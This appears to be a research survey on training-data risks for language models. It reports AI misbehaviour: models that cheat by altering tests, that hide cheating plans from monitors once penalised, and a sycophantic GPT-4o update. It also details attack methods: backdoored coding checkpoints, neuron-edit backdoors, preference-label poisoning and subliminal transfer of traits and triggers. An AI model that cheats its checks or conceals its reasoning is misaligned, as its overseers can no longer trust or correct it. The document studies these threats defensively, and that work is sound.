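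The method is also hard to apply in practice, because a developer screening new data doesn't yet know what will go wrong. The comparison used harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned after fine-tuning. The developer could fine-tune a trial model, see how it misbehaves, trace the behaviour back to the data and train again without the worst examples. That is realistic for a developer with one important dataset, but a service with thousands of customers would have to pay for an extra training run each time.

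Activation-based screens use less computation because the model only has to read each example, which takes about a third as much computation as training on it. *DataShield* measures how far an example shifts the model's activations relative to the compliance direction, in the layer that matters most for safety. It is meant for harmless-looking instruction data, which moderation can't catch. Like any screen built around one direction, it could miss data that is harmful in other ways, such as by encouraging deception without making the model more compliant.

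Screening whole examples may be too coarse. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that choosing whole examples gave only limited gains in safety and usefulness over no selection. Its alternative, TOSS, scores each token with two reference models, one fine-tuned on harmful data and the other on useful examples of the task. The score is the difference between their losses:

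score = loss of the useful model − loss of the harmful model.

A high score means that the harmful model predicted the token much better, so the token probably belongs to a pattern that weakens safety. The developer can then remove that part of the answer and keep the rest. However, the method can detect only patterns similar to those in the harmful model's training data.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply a similar idea to character traits. A persona vector is the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice. To screen a dataset, a developer can compare the answers in it with the answers the model would have given by itself. If a<sub>i</sub> is the model's average activity on training answer i, b<sub>i</sub> is its average activity on its own answer to the same request, and v is the persona vector, the predicted shift over n examples is

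(1 ÷ n) × Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) · v.

A large positive result is a warning that training will strengthen the trait. The developer can also rank individual examples and read the worst ones first.

Betley and colleagues summarise evidence about controlling traits rather than predicting them. Adding or subtracting a persona vector changed the level of emergent misalignment, during training and in the finished model. A related study found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger after training on insecure code and then affected answers on other subjects. These results make it plausible that the same directions could give advance warning, but they don't establish how many bad datasets a screen would catch or how many good ones it would reject. A developer also has to choose beforehand which traits to screen for, so an unexpected one could go unnoticed.

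All of these methods require access to the model's parameters, so a provider can use them to screen a customer's upload, but the customer can't. The server in federated training can't use them either, because it doesn't have access to the text.

### Mixing in safety examples

If a developer can't identify the damaging examples, it can add others to counteract them. This usually means mixing harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, into the fine-tuning data, so that training continues to reinforce refusal while the model learns the new task.

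Adding safety examples to fine-tuning data is inexpensive, but *DataRx* found that randomly chosen examples worked inconsistently. The paper compared easy and hard safety examples on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, using three safety tests, and concluded that it matters which examples are added as well as whether any are. One plausible explanation is that a model learns little from refusing a request it would have refused anyway. A provider that adds the same standard set of refusals to every customer's data may therefore protect some customers' models much less than others.

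Good examples can also reduce emergent misalignment. In work that Betley and colleagues cite, further training on a smaller number of harmless examples made a misaligned model notably less misaligned, even when those examples came from a different narrow field. Such training may help repair accidental damage, but it works less well against backdoors, as the experiments on poisoned pre-training data also showed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors.

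### Testing the model after training

Testing the finished model can catch damage that data screening missed. The basic test is to send the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare how often it complies. If the fine-tuned model complies with none of 300 requests, a tester can be about 95% confident that its true compliance rate on similar requests is below 1%.

A refusal test alone would miss emergent misalignment, since the models fine-tuned on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests. Detecting it requires a separate set of open questions on ordinary subjects. Betley and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code, and some models gave misaligned answers only in that format. A tester should therefore include questions that resemble the fine-tuning data in form but cover other subjects.

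Small amounts of bad data may have effects too rare to appear in a few hundred answers. *CANARY* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, to detect them. It doesn't need labelled examples, and it detected contamination at far lower levels than a classifier reading the model's answers could. But its training data was all synthetic medical advice, so it may not work as well on code or on a general instruction dataset.

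Backdoors are even harder to detect because the test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. Betley and colleagues showed that even emergent misalignment can depend on a trigger, in which case the model would answer questions without the trigger normally.

### Public datasets and checkpoints

Downloaded material makes these problems worse, because the person who prepared it may be the attacker. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in the Microsoft report *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could each cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) places datasets and checkpoints in the same supply chain as the software packages that agents depend on.

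*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers, measured the danger from checkpoints. The team took the role of someone who fine-tunes an open model, plants a backdoor and publishes the result as a useful coding model. When the trigger appeared in material the agent was reading, the model issued a command that could steal data or damage the user's files. The team kept its models private and ran them only in isolated environments.

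| Model | Command-line tasks: clean → backdoored | Software repair: clean → backdoored | Planted command after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.0% → 35.6% | 42.9% → 40.9% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% → 36.5% | 54.3% → 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller backdoored model scored higher than its clean version on one benchmark and almost as high on the other, so a user who compared scores might have preferred it. The larger model lost seven points on software repair, partly because it reasoned for longer and ran out of time. That drop might deter a careful user, but they couldn't tell the reason from the score alone. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks barely affected either backdoor.

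The attack also took a lot of data, with up to about 1,200 poisoned coding sessions and 2,400 clean ones in the training set, and the attacker controlled the whole training process. Someone reading that dataset would have a fair chance of noticing a problem, but people who download only the checkpoint can't inspect the data.

An attacker with access to a model's parameters may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. A compromised account or storage system could give an attacker this access, so a company's own models are exposed too, however well it screens their data.

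Microsoft's main recommendation is to compare every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a model, while Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Advanced AI agents could spot these edits when asked to, but reliable detection required the original parameters. The comparison would probably be less useful against a backdoor like the one in *Kerkoporta*, which comes from fine-tuning, so its changes would also be spread throughout the model. The comparison also requires a trustworthy copy of the base model.

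Microsoft also recommends testing for hidden triggers, which its Trigger in the Haystack scanner is designed to find. Syros and colleagues add that users should test a model with the agent software they plan to run. Their smaller model issued the planted command 97% of the time in Claude Code, the software used to prepare its training data, but only 37% in Codex CLI. Testing in different software could therefore understate the risk.

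Since none of these checks can prove that a checkpoint is safe, both groups of researchers recommend limiting what an agent can do. Microsoft advises giving it only the permissions it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting its outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. These limits work whether the bad behaviour came from a poisoned dataset, an edited neuron or a mistake in fine-tuning. However, like the command checks that Hu and colleagues favour, they don't prevent harmful advice.

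## Preference labels and feedback in alignment training

Preference data can do harm even if every answer in it is harmless. Each record labels one of two answers as better, and if the label is wrong, the model learns to prefer the worse answer. A filter that checks only the text can't detect this, because a wrong label doesn't change the text.

Preference labels can go wrong because raters disagree and make mistakes, because raters share tastes that a developer may not want in a model, or because an attacker mislabels pairs on purpose. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others. For example, collecting more opinions reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove a taste that all the raters share.

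### From a comparison to a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on the comparisons. It gives each answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers answer w to answer l with probability

σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>).

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. If one answer scores 2 points higher, its probability is 88%. Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>), where r<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>l</sub> are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The language model then generates new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A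 penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of answer.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The DPO loss for one pair is

L(w, l) = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) ÷ π<sub>ref</sub>(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π<sub>ref</sub>(l))]).

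Here π(w) is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, and π<sub>ref</sub>(w) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage, gives to the same answer. β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The expression inside σ is the margin, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

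A flipped label swaps w and l, so the training step makes the worse answer more likely instead of the better one. The step can also be unusually large, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks differently from the label. If the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 3, a correct label has a weight of σ(−3), about 0.05, while a flipped label has a weight of σ(3), about 0.95, which is roughly 20 times as large.

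*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that DPO trades robustness for simplicity and suits only carefully cleaned data. Experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, support this only in part. The researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in two public datasets and measured how often each system's answers beat those of the model before preference training. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this win rate fell by about 10 points with a reward model and 16 with DPO. For a smaller Qwen model, it fell by 17 to 20 points with either method. The experiments used the reward model only to pick the best of 20 answers, so the comparison doesn't cover full RLHF.

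### Disagreement and honest mistakes

Raters often disagree. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the people who ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

The share of disagreements is not the share of wrong labels. If two raters each mislabel a pair with probability e, independently of each other, they agree with probability

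(1 − e)² + e².

By this formula, 73% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and 63% to about 25%. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite a higher range, with 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets mislabelled or ambiguous. At a 40% error rate, two raters would agree only 52% of the time, so the top of that range probably includes many pairs in which neither answer is clearly better.

Some disagreement in preference labels reflects different tastes rather than mistakes. One person may want a short answer and another a full explanation. A single reward score has to average the two, which makes the less common preference look like an error. Developers who correct these apparent errors will train a model that suits the majority.

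Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out. In a simple simulation, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on many labels for a single pair. With 20% of the labels flipped, its confidence in the better answer settled near 80%, and with 40% flipped, near 60%, so it still favored the better answer, but less strongly. Mistakes do more harm in real training, because most pairs have only one label and a large model can learn the individual mistakes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which flipping 10% more of the labels cut the win rate by 30%. In the paper's own experiments, the Llama model lost only 5 points on dialogue data after 20% of the labels were flipped, so the damage varies a lot between datasets.

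### Tastes that raters share

Labeling errors that favor the same kind of answer don't cancel out. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comparisons pair a flattering answer with a franker one, and raters choose the flattering answer in 400 of them. Only 4% of the labels are wrong, which would usually count as excellent data, but the labels favor flattery four to one in the comparisons that involve it. Similarly, if raters choose longer answers slightly too often, DPO can train the model to write longer answers whether or not they are better.

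An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such clicks can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

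Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's background instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

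OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and mostly blames its evaluations and its decision to launch. It also failed to check what the feedback data rewarded. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data used in training, so a bias in the clicks would also have improved the trial's results. No attacker was involved, and most of the clicks were probably sincere records of whether someone liked an answer at that moment. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its developer forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let such problems block a release.

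When models replace human raters, the preference labels reflect the models' tendencies instead of the raters' tastes. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, for example, a large model wrote the preferred answers and a small model wrote the rejected ones, so the pairs reward whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including any recurring flaws in the large model's answers.

### Deliberately wrong labels

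Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a rater who tries to plant a backdoor by adding a trigger word to some harmful requests and marking the more harmful answer as better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied a rater who can only change labels and wants the model to write longer answers, which cost more to produce. Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip so that safety scores hardly change. In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested DPO with preference pairs meant to make a model hostile to AI whenever the subject came up.

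| Study | Share of pairs changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | With the trigger, the reward model favoured the safer answer 44% of the time, down from 75% |
| Rando and Tramèr | About 5% | The backdoor reached the finished chatbot |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 5% | The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% | Models learned the planted preference, but it carried over only partly to new answers |

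The first two rows show that corrupting a reward model is much easier than corrupting the chatbot trained with it. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, 0.5% was 212 comparisons and 5% was about 2,100. A rater can influence the reward model's scores but can't write the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, so if the chatbot rarely produces a harmful answer, the corrupted reward model has few chances to reward one. Less poisoned data was enough when training repeated the data more often or the attack covered a single harmful topic. The experiment assumed that the developer used the same prompts in both stages, which helps the attacker.

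Ordinary tests would have missed both of the 2023 attacks. Poisoning 10% of the data did not make Rando and Tramèr's reward models less accurate on prompts without the trigger. RankPoison lowered its reward model's accuracy on safety only from 69.9% to 69.0%, although 73% of the chatbot's answers became longer. Flipping the same number of less carefully chosen labels lengthened only 57% of answers and raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison.

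These percentages are poor safety margins, because a cleverer attacker may need fewer labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, proved limits on the smallest number of label flips needed to steer a model to a chosen target. They also found that known attacks could often achieve the same effect with fewer flips, especially when the dataset is large compared with the number of features the reward model uses. Their theory assumes the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which few raters could.

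Attackers who can add whole pairs have more freedom than those who can only change labels. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models trained on injected pairs preferred the planted kind of answer even to the answers raters had chosen, though no training pair compared the two. An attacker could introduce such pairs through a public dataset. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, notes that developers who rely on outside raters or commercial models usually don't know the full history of their data.

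Surveys treat this stage of training as both a target of attacks and a defence. The survey by Wang and colleagues separates attacks on human feedback from attacks on RLHF, but the categories overlap. It puts the jailbreak backdoor in the first and RankPoison in the second, even though both work by changing preference labels. Chen and colleagues list RLHF among the defences, mainly against bias and made-up facts, but it can serve as one only if most of the labels are sound.

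### Checking raters and pairs

The simplest check is to have several raters label each pair and take the majority view. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. This requires three or five times as many labels. Majority voting also limits a malicious rater but does not stop them. If the other two raters are honest and each err 20% of the time, the malicious rater can make the wrong label win whenever at least one of them errs, which happens on 36% of pairs.

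In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers to it. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these jobs to different people. An attacker could still put a trigger in a prompt, but could not control which answer was preferred.

A developer can also audit raters by mixing in pairs with known answers, though this catches careless raters better than careful attackers. An honest rater who errs on 20% of pairs would get about 10 of 50 test pairs wrong. One who is equally careful but deliberately flips one label in 20 would get 11 or 12 wrong, a difference too small to notice. Someone planting a backdoor could label every pair without the trigger honestly and pass easily. Recording who labelled each pair still helps, because the developer can then remove all of a rater's work if that rater turns out to be malicious.

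Another option is to drop doubtful pairs. To get a cleaner starting point for their experiments, Xu and colleagues removed pairs with similar quality scores from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and kept 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. This discarded nearly a third of the data, and close pairs may be the ones that teach fine distinctions. The filter should catch many of the labels flipped by RankPoison, which tends to target pairs that a clean reward model scores about equally. It would do less against the jailbreak backdoor, where one answer is often much more harmful than the other. Checking for labels that strongly contradict a trusted reward model might work better there, provided that model wasn't trained on the same poisoned data.

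None of these checks would find a preference that all the raters share. To detect one, a developer needs to describe what the labels reward as a whole. A basic way to do this is to count how often the longer answer wins. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that their clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. The poisoned figure looks neutral because it is close to half, so only a comparison with clean data would reveal the change.

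More general tools use a language model to list traits on which the two answers differ, such as flattery, apologies or bullet points, and then count how often the preferred answer has more of each. Counting these traits in thumbs-up data could have given OpenAI an early warning about flattery. The same method would probably miss a backdoor in 0.5% of the pairs, because so few pairs would barely change the totals.

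### Correcting the loss for random mistakes

A developer who can't find the wrong labels can adjust the loss to allow for them. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, with ε below one half. They replace the DPO loss with

[(1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w)] ÷ (1 − 2ε),

where L(l, w) is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed. For ε = 0.2, this becomes

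[0.8 × L(w, l) − 0.2 × L(l, w)] ÷ 0.6 = (4/3) × L(w, l) − (1/3) × L(l, w).

To see why this works, let A be the ordinary loss for a pair with the correct label and B the loss with the label reversed. The developer sees the correct label 80% of the time and the reversed one 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is

0.8 × [(4/3)A − (1/3)B] + 0.2 × [(4/3)B − (1/3)A] = A.

The terms with B cancel, leaving the loss that clean data would have given. The correction doesn't identify any wrong label. On a flipped pair, it pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO does, and it relies on the correct labels to outweigh this. It also needs roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much for ε = 0.2 and 25 times for ε = 0.4.

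Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary DPO and with their own version, using the Llama model and a public set of dialogues. A GPT-5 model judged the answers. The table gives the win rate against the model before preference training.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
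| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Both corrections helped even without added label flips, probably because the original labels already contained mistakes. The benefit was much smaller for separate reward models, where the correction from *Provably Robust DPO* raised the Llama model's average win rate only from 75.5% to 75.7%.

The newer loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. The flipped label in the earlier example had a weight of 0.95 under ordinary DPO, but would have a weight of about 0.12 under the newer loss with the setting for 20% flips. This makes it less important to know the exact error rate, since the theory still holds if a developer overestimates it. However, a correct label also loses influence when the model is confidently wrong.

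People make more labeling mistakes on long or difficult answers, so real mistakes are not spread evenly. Xu and colleagues simulated this by flipping labels in a way that depended on features of each pair, such as length. With 40% of the labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the loss from *Provably Robust DPO* picked the better answer in 47.7% of clean test pairs, below both chance and the 51.9% for ordinary DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also did slightly worse with that loss than with ordinary DPO, at 64.0% against 65.0%. The results for the quality of written answers were mixed.

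Their alternative estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair estimated at 50% has no influence on training, and above 50% the method can treat the label as reversed. It scored 70.8% with the small model and 78.9% with the larger one. But the test favoured the method, because it estimated mistakes from answer length and the simulated mistakes depended partly on length.

A deliberate attack violates the assumption that label errors are random. Suppose that 0.5% of all labels are wrong, all of them on prompts with the trigger. A developer who knew the overall rate would set ε to 0.005, which hardly changes the loss. But the flip rate among prompts with the trigger is 100%. Those prompts have no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, so a higher ε would only make the model learn the backdoor faster.

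### Transcripts in which the model cheated

In reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, the program's score takes the place of a rater's label. The score is wrong if the model cheats, for example by altering the tests that its code is supposed to pass. The attempt still gets a full score, so training makes cheating more likely. Because the same trick is rewarded every time, the error is more like a bias shared by raters than a random mistake. Learning to cheat can also cause emergent misalignment, so the model may behave badly on tasks well beyond coding.

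Developers can drop transcripts that contain cheating, but a detector will miss some of them. If 10% of the successful transcripts contain cheating and the detector finds 90% of those, about 1.1% of the remaining successful transcripts will still contain it. Further training will then favour whatever tricks the detector misses.

Even perfect detection of cheating may not prevent a model from learning to cheat. In 2025 Ariana Azarbal and colleagues had a model write solutions under an instruction that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the instruction. The model cheated more afterwards, probably because the honest solutions still contained reasoning about ways to cheat.

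Relabelling keeps a transcript in which the model cheated but gives it a low score, so that training discourages cheating. False alarms do more harm here than when transcripts are discarded, because they penalise honest work instead of only wasting it. The penalty can also teach the model to hide its cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat could make it hide the plan and keep cheating.

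Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, changes the prompt instead of the score. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to that instruction rather than learn it as a general habit. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code.

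Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method in 2025 on models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding exercises. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to wider misbehaviour such as sabotage. The method requires the developer to know which behaviour to name, and the added instruction could later trigger that behaviour.

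If a developer can find the flaw in an exercise, fixing it is safer than relying on any of the three methods, because the trick then no longer earns a reward.

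## Training data written by models

Models write much of the text that other models learn from, so a fault in one model can pass to another. Developers use this synthetic data at every stage of training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares two kinds used in pre-training, rephrased web pages and model-generated "textbooks". Models also write mid-training questions, fine-tuning answers and preference pairs, as they did for Olmo 3.

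A model that has a fact wrong tends to repeat the mistake wherever the fact comes up, so the training data it writes may contain the mistake thousands of times. Mistakes by many human writers are more varied. Models can also pass on a political slant, as Ai2 found with the answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

Synthetic text can also contain private details memorised by the model that wrote it. At the 0.4% to 0.9% rate that Barmina and colleagues measured for everyday prompts, roughly 9,000 to 20,000 of the 2.25 million fine-tuning answers for Olmo 3's larger Think model would contain a long passage copied from the generating model's training data. Chat models may copy less, and much of the copied text would be harmless code, but a developer who removes personal details only from human-written text would miss any in the copied passages.

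### Loss of variety

Training on model output can also make text less varied. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain village custom, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The probability that none of them mentions the custom is

0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 37%.

If a model trains only on documents written by an earlier model, it can't learn about a custom those documents never mention. When this repeats over many generations, rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear first, and eventually the text may stop resembling the original. Researchers call this model collapse. Real models lose variety faster than a perfect model would, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

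Whether collapse occurs depends mainly on what happens to the human text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data completely replaces real data in each generation. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) summarises earlier results for other arrangements.

| What each new model trains on | Result |
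|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | Collapse |
| The original human data and all synthetic data so far | Collapse is avoidable, even as the human share approaches zero |
| The original human data and the latest model's output | Stable if the synthetic share is small enough |
| New human data and synthetic data | A trade-off between using more synthetic data and keeping quality |

Keeping the original documents in the training data helps prevent model collapse because rare information, such as a village custom, is still in them no matter how much synthetic text is added. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this result under standard statistical assumptions, but it also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens very quickly even though all the earlier data is kept.

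Researchers have not agreed on a minimum share of human data. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These claims are less contradictory than they seem, because a model can stop improving with more data without becoming worse. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing definitions of model collapse, points out that researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse.

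Most of these results come from simple statistical models. *Break Step* (2026) tested language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those. Variety, measured by the share of four-word phrases that were unique, fell fastest in models such as StableLM-3B and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B. This was a harsh test because the loop added no human text.

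A developer who keeps old human text and adds synthetic text to it is fairly safe from model collapse. Replacing old web crawls with new ones gives less protection, because newer pages are more likely to have been written by models.

### Traits hidden in number lists

Filters can look for errors, slant and private details in synthetic text, but a model can also pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the main experiment:

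1. Researchers instruct a model, the "teacher", to love owls and have it generate number sequences.
2. Software removes any output that refers to the trait.
3. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Teachers also passed on misalignment through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

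A model can also pass on a preference through ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Training a student model on 10,000 of these paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, though the effect was small or uncertain for three other animals. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points when every sentence the teacher paraphrased insulted dolphins.

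*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex behaviour in Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters. In its chess experiment, a player could win only by tampering with the game.

| Behaviour | Student's training text | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to general instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
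| Answering in French after a female name | About 90,000 number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 100,000 number lists | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is a backdoor, and the student learned it from lists that contained neither names nor French. In the last two rows, however, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the token it chose. When the student had only the chosen tokens, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million lists, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. A few hundred examples with full probabilities transferred a trait almost exactly, while tens of thousands without them did not. The risk is greatest for a company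 that trains on its own models' outputs, because it has the probabilities.

### Why the starting model matters

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from the Qwen letter-counting teacher, and the Nemotron model's accuracy stayed at about 9.5%. Training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

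Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation considers a single training step. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on number prompts then change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The student starts from the same parameters, so it has the same J. If it takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by about ηJ<sup>T</sup>JΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

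Δ · (ηJ<sup>T</sup>JΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, learning to imitate the teacher moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it, never the opposite way. A student with different parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only steps near the shared starting point, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a longer run with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to match three meaningless extra outputs of the teacher. It still recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. 78% of its training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit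 recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%.

In language models, the trait may pass from teacher to student as a single direction in the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in a consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its preference for the animal. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them. This explanation may not apply to skills, since no single direction that Dubiński and colleagues tried matched their best letter-counting student.

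Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains only a small addition to the model. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the background instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

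Kitkana and Arora still saw the effect when they trained all of their classifier's parameters, and many developers use LoRA, so calling the effect an artifact is too dismissive. The effect's sensitivity to instructions makes testing harder, because a tester whose instructions differ from those in the training data could miss a trait that users would see.

An auditor may be unable, even in principle, to find anything suspicious in the data. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note by Long and Paulo (2026), describes changing a model's favourite animal using truly random numbers, without a teacher model. They calculated which numbers would push the model away from the chosen animal and left those out of the training loss.

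### Clean data that strengthens poison

Adding clean data usually weakens poison or makes no difference. In one earlier study of subliminal learning, the effect almost disappeared when a quarter of the training data came from an unbiased teacher. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the poison when the poisoned examples share a trigger.

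Researchers told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue number lists for a user named Michael. A filter kept only replies made up of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned student models on different mixtures of these examples and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

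| Training data | Answers in German when the question mentioned Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same lists, trained for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |

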